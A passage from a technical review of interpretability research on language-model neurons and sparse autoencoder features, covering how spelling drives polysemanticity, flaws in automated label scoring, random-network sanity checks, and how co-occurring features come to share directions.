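For each pair, they recorded the neurons' activations on the target word in both sentences and calculated the cosine similarity of the two vectors. In all nine models they tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the two senses of "bank" overlapped more than "bank" and "shore" did. If meaning mattered more than spelling, "bank" and "shore" would have overlapped more.

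The lexical contribution ratio expresses how large the difference is:

ratio = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest of the models, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. The difference is 0.041 and the ratio is 0.45, so the difference must have been divided by about 0.091.

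If shared spelling and shared meaning contribute additively to similarity, the ratio of 0.45 implies that spelling accounts for roughly 73% of the overlap, not 45%. Let S be the similarity added by a shared spelling and M the similarity added by a shared meaning. The ratio is (S − M)/(S + M), so it would be zero if the two contributed equally. With a difference of 0.041 and a sum of 0.091, S is about 0.066 and M about 0.025. Ait Hou and Hwa report that departures from additivity are below 0.04 in every model, but in LLaMA-2-70B a departure close to that limit would be as large as the gap itself.

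The ratio falls in later layers. In GPT-2 it drops from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, as we would expect if the model identifies the word first and then uses context to determine its meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa also found a ratio of 0.71 for GPT-2's token embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before any other processing. Every layer after the first is below 0.71, so the effect of spelling mostly fades over the whole network, although Ait Hou and Hwa take the slightly higher value in the first layer as a sign that the model amplifies it.

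The comparison probably also understates the contribution of meaning slightly, because synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, whereas two occurrences of "bank" are spelled identically.

SAEs do not remove the problem. Ait Hou and Hwa call a feature sense-blind if it fires for both senses of a word and its average strengths for the two differ by less than half the spread within each sense. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18–36% of the features active on an ambiguous word were sense-blind, depending on the layer. In GPT-2's first layer, a word activated about 34 features, about 10 of them sense-blind. A dictionary four times as large gave much the same percentages. These classifications are noisy because each sense had only about ten sentences. Even a feature that responds identically to both senses would exceed the cut-off by chance about a quarter of the time, and so be counted as separating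 them.

Their most striking example is feature 5132 in an SAE for GPT-2. It is sense-blind for 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". Its Neuronpedia label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", is clearly misleading, because the feature fires on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa's conclusion that the feature encodes word form is less convincing. A feature that fires equally for 232 differently spelled words does not represent any one of those spellings, and one active on nearly half of all inputs could be sense-blind for many reasons, such as responding to a word's position or grammatical role.

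Ait Hou and Hwa accept that features for word forms are useful. A model has to recognise "bank" before it can determine which kind of bank the text is about, so some part of it should respond to the word in every sense. They claim only that such responses are not evidence of superposition, and their experiments support this. A simple classifier using only the sense-blind neurons of GPT-2 identified the word about 85% of the time but its sense only 42% of the time, close to guessing. Disabling neurons that do separate the senses reduced the model's accuracy at telling senses apart by 8 percentage points from 73%, while disabling sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than one point.

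A feature that responds to a word regardless of its sense may be perfectly readable if its label is "the word *bank*". Problems arise when the label names a topic, or when a researcher counts loans and rivers as two unrelated concepts that share a neuron. The overlap between playing cards and authors of economic studies in Gong and colleagues' list seems to be an example.

It is less clear how many polysemantic neurons have such a simple explanation. Among sentences built around ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared the target word. But when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the usual measure of polysemanticity for spelling, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 were no longer counted as polysemantic. They consider this a lower bound, because the correction covers only the 50 clearest word detectors for each word. Even so, the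 result falls far short of explaining polysemanticity in general, and shared spelling can't account for a neuron that responds to academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### How label scores work

Label scores come from several versions of the prediction test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) compare four of them, each with a language model as the judge:

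| Method | What the judge has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the feature's strength on every token of a text | Correlation with the actual strengths |
| Detection | Pick out the snippets on which the feature fires | How well the judge separates the two groups |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the tokens marked in a snippet fit the label | How well the judge separates correct from incorrect marks |
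| Purity | Rate how well each text fits the label | Whether the best-fitting texts activate the feature most strongly |

A judge can sometimes do well without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for a GPT-2 Small SAE. In snippets where the feature fires, the software marks only tokens that reach at least 30% of the snippet's highest activation. In non-matching snippets, it marks a fixed number of tokens, calculated from all the tokens that activate the feature even slightly. The non-matching snippets therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number to expect in non-matching snippets, was 96.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for language models that had read the labels. On a new set of 500 features, a rule without that extra information still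 beat the language models, by 90.2% to 84.4%.

The language models weren't necessarily counting marks, since one judge's score stayed about the same when Chen removed the difference in marks. In a separate simulation test, the correlation between another model's predictions and the actual activations was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so labels do carry information about features. But a fuzzing score of 84% is less impressive given that counting marks gives a higher one.

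Scores for individual features are also unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features, on a scale where 1 means that every feature keeps its score. When they drew a new random sample of example texts, the four methods had values between −0.08 and 0.35. The ten best-scoring features in one sample often overlapped with the top ten in another no more than expected by chance. Fuzzing was unreliable even when they only reworded the labels. Averages over many features were much steadier. Across four collections of text, the mean detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. Comparing two averages can therefore be informative even if a single feature's score is not.

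A low score can come from a poor label or from a feature that no label would fit. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) therefore score features without writing labels for them.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

If label scores measured how well an SAE recovers what a model has learned, they should collapse for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

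- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, matched to the original weights in mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- a control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurs

In the control, the word "small" enters the network as a different vector every time, so no feature can respond to it consistently. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features and then acted as the judge in a fuzzing test. The score was the probability that the judge ranked a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5.

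In Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained model and the random ones overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed close to 0.5. At small sizes such as Pythia-70M, the random models scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The judge is also unlikely to have exploited marks in the way Chen describes, since that should have raised the control's score too.

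This seems to happen because a random network still receives ordinary language. Except in the control, each token has a fixed embedding, and the random layers apply the same calculations to it every time. The vector for "small" therefore stays recognisable several layers later, and an SAE can assign a direction to it. Heap and colleagues argue that this structure survives because, if an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by any fixed matrix transforms those directions but keeps their strengths the same. In toy experiments, small random networks also appeared to make such structure more pronounced. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects matters more in language models.

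The printed examples make the result less mysterious. All three texts shown for one feature from a random network activate it on the word "small", and its label begins with "Adjectives describing size". Nothing in those texts suggests that it would also fire on "huge". The label may therefore be too broad, but a fuzzing test probably wouldn't show this, because few of the incorrectly marked tokens are other words for size. Another feature fires on "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. This is unsurprising, because the network hasn't been trained and the three uses share a spelling. A third feature responds to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. Its label describes people or entities with authority over something, which is the kind of unfounded topic a labelling model might produce when the examples share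 only a spelling.

A different measure does separate trained from random models. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated how its total activation is spread over different tokens in its strongest examples. If p is the share that falls on a given token, the entropy of the distribution is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A feature that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It was generally lower in the random models and did not increase in the same way, which suggests that most of their features remain specific to one or a few tokens.

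High entropy alone does not show that a feature is meaningful, since the control had the highest entropy and its labels were useless. The trained Pythia-6.9B stood out because some of its features had both high entropy and a good label score, meaning that they fired on many different tokens but a short description still predicted where. In the random versions, features with higher entropy tended to have worse labels.

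Heap and colleagues claim that average label scores are poor evidence for what SAEs find in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing there. Earlier work supports this. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer network with random weights and found many features for single tokens, but few others they could interpret. In *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues compared a trained Pythia-1B with a random version. The trained model's SAEs had only slightly better label scores, but did much better at sparse probing, which checks whether a few features can classify texts by properties such as a person's profession.

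Another test in the collection, Targeted Probe Perturbation, favoured the random model. That result probably deserves little weight, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that this test was too unreliable to use and that a version of sparse probing was the most reliable of those examined.

### Random dictionaries for trained networks

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B but restricted what the SAEs could learn. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so training could adjust the threshold at which a feature fires but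 not the pattern it responds to.

The main results look damaging because the restricted SAEs had an average label score of 0.87, close to the 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. This score is GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at deciding which of 100 text sequences activate a feature, when half of them do. The restricted SAEs also came close on sparse probing with a single feature and on editing, in which researchers change feature values so that the model, for example, places Paris in Japan but still associates it with the French language.

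| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single restricted version matches ordinary training on every measure. The headline figure for probing comes from the SAE with fixed directions, which does much worse at editing, while the figures for editing and labels come from the one whose directions could move. With only three training runs per version, ordinary SAEs did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on the two tasks, across two models and three layers, although the difference was often small.

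The label result is also less surprising than it sounds, because a label describes when a feature fires, and the encoder determines that. The SAE that scored almost as well as an ordinary one had a trained encoder. When the encoder's weights were random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

Keeping a direction near its random start is also a loose restriction. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore align a "random" direction quite strongly with something the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity to about 0.31. The probing score then fell to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.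 Both are still fairly close to the scores from ordinary training, so the loose limit does not fully explain the results.

Their other experiment directly tests whether SAEs find the right directions. They generated artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, three of four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all among the most common. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance, which researchers would usually consider a reasonable fit. So an SAE can reproduce a model's activity fairly well even when many of its directions don't match the ones that produced that activity.

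However, the artificial data may be harder than real activations. When directions are random, the reading for a feature of strength 1 includes interference from the other active features of about √(active features / dimensions). This is √(20/100), or 0.45, in the artificial data and √(160/2,304), or 0.26, for an SAE on Gemma with 160 active features.

Defenders of SAEs might say that single features matter less than groups, which could represent a concept together. Korznikov and colleagues answer that researchers label and manipulate features one at a time, so the objection concedes much of their criticism. They also repeated the probing test with five features instead of one, and the best restricted SAEs scored 3.0% to 7.9% below the ordinary ones. They present their work as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as proof that SAEs don't work.

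Testing how features affect the model's output may be a better way to detect a random dictionary. Paulo and colleagues built an SAE from 131,072 random directions and found that intervening on its features changed the output in ways nobody could interpret. This was true even in late layers, where a trained SAE's features tend to have the clearest effects.

### Several descriptions for one feature

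One label may also be too few for a feature that responds to several kinds of text. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, developed a method that writes five descriptions for each feature:

1. They collect about 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the feature's activations, which covers a wider range than the few strongest examples.
2. They convert the excerpts into text embeddings and sort them into five clusters of similar texts.
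3. They show the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each cluster to a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which describes what they have in common.

The feature probably has one meaning if the five descriptions resemble each other, and is probably polysemantic otherwise. Earlier researchers had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but its descriptions were about quantities, personal experiences and the words "a" and "an".

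Kopf and colleagues test a feature's description by having a language model write new texts that fit it. The score is the probability that one of these texts activates the feature more than an unrelated text does.

| Features tested | Best of the five descriptions | Average of the five | Earlier method with one description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
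| SAE features in GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SAE features in Gemma 2 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The 0.85 overstates how good the descriptions are, because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if all of them are guesses. When Kopf and colleagues gave the GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The real descriptions scored 0.20 higher, so they do capture something about the neurons, but a typical one is no better than the single description from the older method.

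The weak results for SAE features are harder to explain. SAE features are supposed to be easier to interpret than neurons, and Kopf and colleagues see the scores as further reason to doubt this. The method may also be a poor fit for SAE features. It always produces five clusters, so a feature with one clear meaning gets five variations on the same description. SAE features are also completely inactive on most texts, which produces many ties. The score counts a tie as a failure, which might be why the average for Gemma 2 is below 0.5.

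### Features that miss matching text

A label can describe every text on which a feature fires and still be unreliable for predicting when it fires. Suppose a feature fires on half of all mentions of watermelons and on nothing else. The labelling model is given only texts about watermelons, so it writes "watermelons". The test then mixes texts that activate the feature with random texts, which hardly ever mention watermelons. The judge gets nearly every text right, and the label receives an almost perfect score. But someone who used the label to predict whether the feature fires on new texts about watermelons would be wrong half the time.

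Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for features like this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. They left the feature's label out of the instructions so that a feature wouldn't fail just because its label was too broad. In early trials, including labels had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

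They applied the method to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. Of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts written by GPT-4.1-mini, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth. In a blind check, human raters found that the texts that failed to activate a feature resembled the original examples almost as closely as genuine ones did, so poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini is not the main reason for the failures.

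Tian and colleagues' six per cent figure applies only to features that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and remained active when the surrounding text was cut to ten tokens on either side. These criteria excluded 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. Rare features, and those that depend on a longer context, may well be less sensitive than the ones tested.

Larger dictionaries also had lower sensitivity. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. One known cause is feature absorption. An SAE may have a general feature for mathematics and a specific one for algebra. Because training rewards using few features at a time, the general feature can stop firing on texts about algebra, where the specific one already fires. The label "mathematics" then has an exception that can't be seen in any of the feature's examples.

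Low sensitivity also affects measurements of how often two features fire together. If a doctor feature and a hospital feature each fire on only half of the passages that mention their subject, and their misses are independent, both will fire on only a quarter of the passages that mention both doctors and hospitals. Counting how often they fire together would then make the link look much weaker in the model than it is in the texts. Absorption could make the misses more systematic, for example if a surgeon feature fired in place of the doctor feature on exactly the passages set in hospitals.

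### Wrong labels in a search for unrelated pairs

A good label score shows that a description helps separate texts that activate a feature from mostly unrelated ones. Random labels fail this test, and so did the labels in Heap and colleagues' control. But a good score doesn't show whether the feature responds to a topic or a recurring word unless the test includes near misses, such as "huge" for a feature that fires on "small". It also doesn't show that the model learned the feature in training, uses it to produce its output, or activates it every time the description applies.

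These weaknesses matter more for pairs of features than for single ones. A wrong label is one of the easiest ways for an overlapping pair to pass Gong and colleagues' filter for dissimilar labels. If 10% of features had badly wrong labels, 19% of pairs would contain at least one of them. If a wrong label also always made a pair look dissimilar, while only 15% of overlapping pairs with correct labels looked that way, then 61% of the pairs that pass the filter would have a wrong label (0.19 / (0.19 + 0.81 × 0.15)).

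The inputs to this calculation are illustrative, and the judges could check each label against its texts. Requiring a matching pair in the other model should also remove many isolated errors, but not those a labelling model makes consistently, such as naming a topic for a feature that only detects a word. Two models trained on English text will both have features for common words, and the same labelling model may well misdescribe them in the same way. Some of the pairs that seem to have no readable link may therefore be ordinary pairs with bad labels.

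## Thematic association: features that appear in the same texts

Language models often give related features similar directions. We might expect this of the features for doctors and hospitals, for example, because the two appear in many of the same texts. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, however, kept features that occurred together at right angles when there was room, because otherwise each would have distorted the other's reading. One explanation for the closeness in real models, from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, is that overlap can make the readings more accurate if two features occur together often enough.

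### How overlap can help

Prieto and colleagues study a small network that compresses a list of feature strengths into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the list. Each feature has a direction w, and the network rebuilds the strength of feature i as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

Here fᵢ is feature i's original strength, ‖wᵢ‖² is the squared length of its direction, b is a fixed offset, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The feature's own signal is ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ. The sum over all the other features is the interference. Each active feature j adds its strength multiplied by wᵢ · wⱼ, the cosine similarity of the two directions multiplied by both their lengths.

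If every direction has length 1, a feature's own signal is already correct, so any interference is an error. With shorter directions, interference can supply the missing part of the signal. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" share one direction with a squared length of 0.5, and the offset is zero. The product wᵢ · wⱼ is then also 0.5.

| Words in the text | Reading for "December" | Reading for "Christmas" |
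|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Only "December" | 0.5 | 0.5 (false) |
| Only "Christmas" | 0.5 (false) | 0.5 |

The network recovers both words exactly when they appear together, but when only one appears, it registers both at half strength, including the absent one. This arrangement uses only one dimension, and the squared lengths of the two words' directions add up to 1. Two perpendicular directions of length 1 would produce no errors, but they would use two dimensions and their squared lengths would add up to 2. The smaller total is an advantage under weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights that developers often use in training.

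Whether sharing pays depends on how often the words occur together. Suppose the network has only one dimension for the two words, and consider 100 texts that contain at least one of them. When the words appear apart, each is alone equally often. The total squared error for three possible arrangements is:

| Arrangement | Together in 80 of 100 texts | Together in 2 of 100 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared direction, squared length 0.5 each | 10 | 49 |
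| Opposite directions, length 1 each | 160 | 4 |
| Only "December" stored, length 1 | 90 | 51 |

Opposite directions work best for words that rarely appear in the same text, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The shared direction works best for words that usually appear together, and it works better than opposite directions once the words appear together in more than a fifth of the texts.

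The possible reduction in total squared length grows with the number of features. If 10,000 features each have a direction of length 1, the squared lengths add up to 10,000. If 200 underlying patterns fully determined which features occur together, a network could rebuild all 10,000 features with a total of only 200. Real text fits such patterns only approximately, so some interference is still noise, and the network needs the ReLU and a negative offset to remove it.

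### The bag-of-words experiment

Prieto and colleagues tested this mechanism on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

1. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out prepositions and other very common words.
2. They divided the text into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs, and turned each chunk into a list of 10,000 zeros and ones showing which words it contains. The list ignores word order and repetition, which is why researchers call it a bag of words.
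3. They trained the network on about 1.6 million chunks to compress each list into far fewer numbers, such as 200 or 1,000, and rebuild it.

The features in this experiment are words chosen in advance. No one has to extract or label them, so a misleading label can't distort the result.

With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters such as sports, proper names and verbs. The science cluster had separate areas for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. Both results fit the explanation, since sharing directions saves space when dimensions are few and reduces the squared weights that weight decay penalises. But the evidence for the clusters is mostly visual. It comes from two-dimensional maps, which can make groups look more separate than they are. The maps are coloured by categories that a language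 model proposed and the researchers corrected by hand.

The network's directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order. In WikiText, January appears with February and December more often than with August, and its direction is likewise closer to theirs than to August's. The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" lie near those of the months they appear with. "December" therefore strengthens the reading for "Christmas", but if a chunk of text mentions all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancel and don't produce a false reading for "Christmas".

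The researchers also measured how much context helps the network rebuild a word. When "Christmas" is the only word in the list, the network rebuilds it at a strength of about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the held-out chunks that contain "Christmas", the other words bring that strength closer to 1. The network can hardly rebuild "Beatles" or the band members' surnames alone, but it rebuilds them fairly well in real chunks. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, context helped in every held-out chunk, because words such as "barometric" usually appear with it. When related words appear without "Christmas" or "Beatles", the negative offset mostly prevents a false reading.

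Filtering therefore remains important, since in a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words could be recovered reasonably well without the ReLU, but another 4,073 needed it. As the researchers added dimensions, the months became perpendicular, while Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. If language models behave similarly, some thematic overlaps in a small model may disappear in a wider one even though the features still appear in the same texts.

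Words that the network rebuilt poorly still formed meaningful clusters. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the network places such a word among the words it usually appears with, but stores little about the word itself. So a feature's neighbours can reveal its topic even if the network barely distinguishes the feature from them.

The clusters also appeared with text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and in a two-layer transformer. Transformers are the type of network used in language models, but this one's task was to report which words had appeared so far, which is close to the original task. Neither experiment shows that training a model to predict the next token also produces these clusters.

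Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, provide evidence closer to ordinary language models. They start from word embeddings, which depend only on how often words appear near each other. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is approximately

Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the words appear in the same window of text, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. M is about 0.69 for words that meet twice as often as chance predicts and −0.69 for words that meet half as often. If M for two months depends only on the number of months between them, the main coordinates of month t are proportional to cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12), which form a circle. The researchers found the predicted circle in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside a large language model.

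They then deleted every sentence that named two months and trained the embeddings again. The circle still appeared at moderate embedding sizes. Many other words vary with the seasons, so December and January can still be close together because both appear with words such as "snow". Two features may therefore overlap because they occur with the same other features, even if they rarely occur with each other. Counting how often the two occur together would miss this.

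In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the argument to more general kinds of symmetry. They use it to explain why some large language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere.

### Incidental and structural overlap

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons that features overlap. Incidental interference occurs when a model saves space by using the same dimensions for topics that rarely appear together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, and relies on context to tell them apart. Structural interference reflects a real relationship between features, as when the days of the week share a space that preserves their order.

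Their illustration has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. Cosine similarities are −0.5 within the triangle, −1 between heads and tails, and 0 between features from different games. Ivanov and colleagues recover this grouping, which a list of the five directions doesn't show, by analyzing all the features together instead of one pair at a time. They use the matrix F = WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the feature directions. F stretches the plane of the triangle by a factor of 1.5 and the heads-tails axis by 2, regardless of the order of the features.

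Geometry alone can't show that an overlap is structural, because the rock-paper-scissors triangle has exactly the same shape as the triangle into which a toy network packs three unrelated features. We also need to know when the features fire. If two features have a large positive overlap and often appear in the same texts, constructive interference is a plausible explanation. If they never appear together, they may still appear with the same other features, as the months do after the deletion, or the overlap may be incidental. Checking when features fire would also help interpret the overlapping pairs in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M that have no visible link.

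Some structure doesn't come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the data contained no groups of cities that usually went together. The network still learned a map, and the researchers could read the coordinates of held-out cities from it almost perfectly. The network needed those coordinates to do the task. An ordered arrangement in a language model may likewise reflect a quantity the model uses in its calculations rather than a shared context.

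### Features that fire in the same passages

Li and colleagues were the first to map co-activation and direction for SAE features on a large scale. They ran 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large and varied text collection, through Gemma 2 2B and used an SAE with about 16,000 features on one of the model's middle layers. They took up to four 256-token blocks from each document and recorded which features fired at a strength above 1 anywhere in each block.

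Li and colleagues tried five ways to turn these counts into a score for each pair. Suppose a doctor feature is active in 100 of 10,000 blocks and a hospital feature in 80. The table shows the five scores when the features share 40 blocks and when they share only one, about the number expected by chance.

| Measure | Definition | 40 shared blocks | 1 shared block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | Blocks where both or neither fire / all blocks | 0.990 | 0.982 |
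| Jaccard | Shared blocks / blocks where at least one fires | 0.286 | 0.006 |
| Dice | 2 × shared blocks / sum of the two features' blocks | 0.444 | 0.011 |
| Overlap coefficient | Shared blocks / blocks of the rarer feature | 0.500 | 0.013 |
| Phi coefficient | Correlation between the two features' presence | 0.442 | 0.002 |

Simple matching hardly distinguishes the two cases, because most features are inactive in most blocks. The phi coefficient distinguishes them and corrects for how often each feature fires. It gave the closest match between co-activation and direction in the experiment.

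The researchers then grouped the features by these scores and called the groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. When they divided the features into two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. When they used three, the English lobe split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat and parliamentary proceedings, and one for scientific papers. The grouping did not use the features' directions, but the lobes occupied different areas on a map based on those directions.

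To test the correspondence, the researchers grouped the features again, this time by the cosine similarity of their directions, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled groups. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the level for random directions.

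These figures rule out chance but don't measure how strong the correspondence is, because with thousands of features, even modest agreement can be many standard deviations above zero. Part of the agreement may also come from how an SAE works. If two features have similar directions, an activation vector that aligns with one usually aligns with the other, so both tend to fire on the same token and therefore in the same block. Using random directions removes both this effect and any effect of shared subject matter, so the test can't separate the two. A better test of a thematic link would count only blocks in which the features fire on different tokens.

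Individual features with similar directions also had higher phi coefficients than randomly chosen ones, but the difference was smaller in the first layer than in the middle layer. Many features in early layers represent single tokens, so this fits the idea that the link between direction and co-occurrence depends on context that later layers add. Li and colleagues do not explain why the structure forms. Constructive interference is one possible reason, though no one has shown that it produces these particular lobes.

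For constructive interference to work, related features must influence the same activation vector, and firing somewhere in the same 256 tokens may not be enough. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a feature's signal can outlast the token that activates it. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik measured how far later activation vectors extended along the feature's direction in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The signal faded more slowly in real documents than in a control that joined sentences from different documents. If a doctor feature fires in one sentence, some of its signal may still be present when the word "hospital" appears in the next.

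Luo and colleagues then built an SAE that carries each feature's activity forward:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

Here aₜ is the feature's new activation on token t, hₜ is its running state, and training sets λ separately for each feature. When λ is 0.99, the state halves in about 69 tokens. Most features faded quickly, but a small group faded slowly. A simple classifier using only the slowest features identified the text's current subject nearly as well as one using features the researchers had selected with the help of subject labels. So some information about the subject persists across tokens. The original feature may not persist, though, since other features for the same subject could overlap with its direction and produce much the same measurement.

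### Themes, topics and text formats

These findings show that related features can share a context, but a thematic relation also requires complementary roles in a scene. Xiao and colleagues note that many standard word-similarity tests measure a looser relatedness between any two words that share contexts. "Doctor" and "hospital" are related in both senses, while "doctor" and "lawyer" may often appear in the same news stories without having complementary roles in a scene.

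The lobes are evidence only for looser relatedness. Chat comments and parliamentary proceedings share little subject matter, but both consist of people taking turns to speak, so their features may be related by format. The researchers also named the lobes by checking which sources in The Pile activated them most, a method that can identify kinds of document but not scenes or events.

The bag-of-words clusters are also mixed. Some, such as verbs and proper names, are grammatical groups. The months are related taxonomically because they are things of the same kind. The deletion experiment suggests why taxonomic relations arise so easily. Words that can replace each other, such as "January" and "February", appear with the same other words whether or not they appear with each other. "December" and "Christmas" are closer to a thematic pair. A medical cluster may contain both kinds of relation,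 since doctors and nurses have similar roles, while doctors and hospitals have complementary ones.

Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that SAEs should be expected to find topics. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of recurring themes, such as 70% medicine and 30% law. They assume the vector for a document is a sum of many small contributions from different topics, plus random noise. Under some further assumptions, finding the most probable mixture leads to the same objective as training an SAE with a penalty on the strengths of its features. They conclude that SAE features are better seen as components of themes than as separate controls for a model's behaviour.

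However, their argument concerns vectors for whole documents or images. A model's activity on a single token also has to represent spelling, grammar and what comes next, so the result does not show that token-level features are topics. "Theme" also means something different here than in psychology. A topic model can put doctor, nurse, hospital and illness in one theme without recording how they are related.

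Groups of features can mainly reflect format when the texts differ mainly in format. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, grouped 2,048 features of a GPT-2 Small SAE by the tokens that appear near their strong activations and how those tokens occur together. The groups reflected punctuation, code-like templates and writing systems. But the researchers had generated the text from templates for 13 formats, including Python code, web addresses and e-mail headers, so such groups were likely. Grouping the features by direction produced no cluster dominated by alphabetic tokens. This small experiment provides little evidence about natural text, but it shows how much the choice of texts can affect the groups.

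Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, find more specific groups. They measured the similarity between the sets of active features in 30,000 snippets from The Pile. One group, which they describe as political conferences, includes a United Nations summit and a meeting between Canadian premiers and federal ministers, but also a beauty-industry event and cancer researchers in New York who renamed a gene. Many of the snippets connect an organisation or public figure with a place, which comes closer to a shared scene than "scientific papers" does. Several descriptions could fit the group, though, and the gene story suggests that "political" is too narrow.

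The same method did not reproduce finer distinctions that people make. Bolik and colleagues compared the active features for the name of a category, such as "bird", with those for its members. For most categories, the similarity had almost no correlation with how typical people consider each member. For example, people rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. This tests taxonomic structure, so it doesn't rule out thematic links, but it shows that a method can find recognisable groups of texts without matching human judgements about the concepts in them. A direct test would need human ratings of thematic links and a comparison of doctor and hospital with equally frequent pairs that share a topic or format but no scene.

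### Dictionaries that change between training runs

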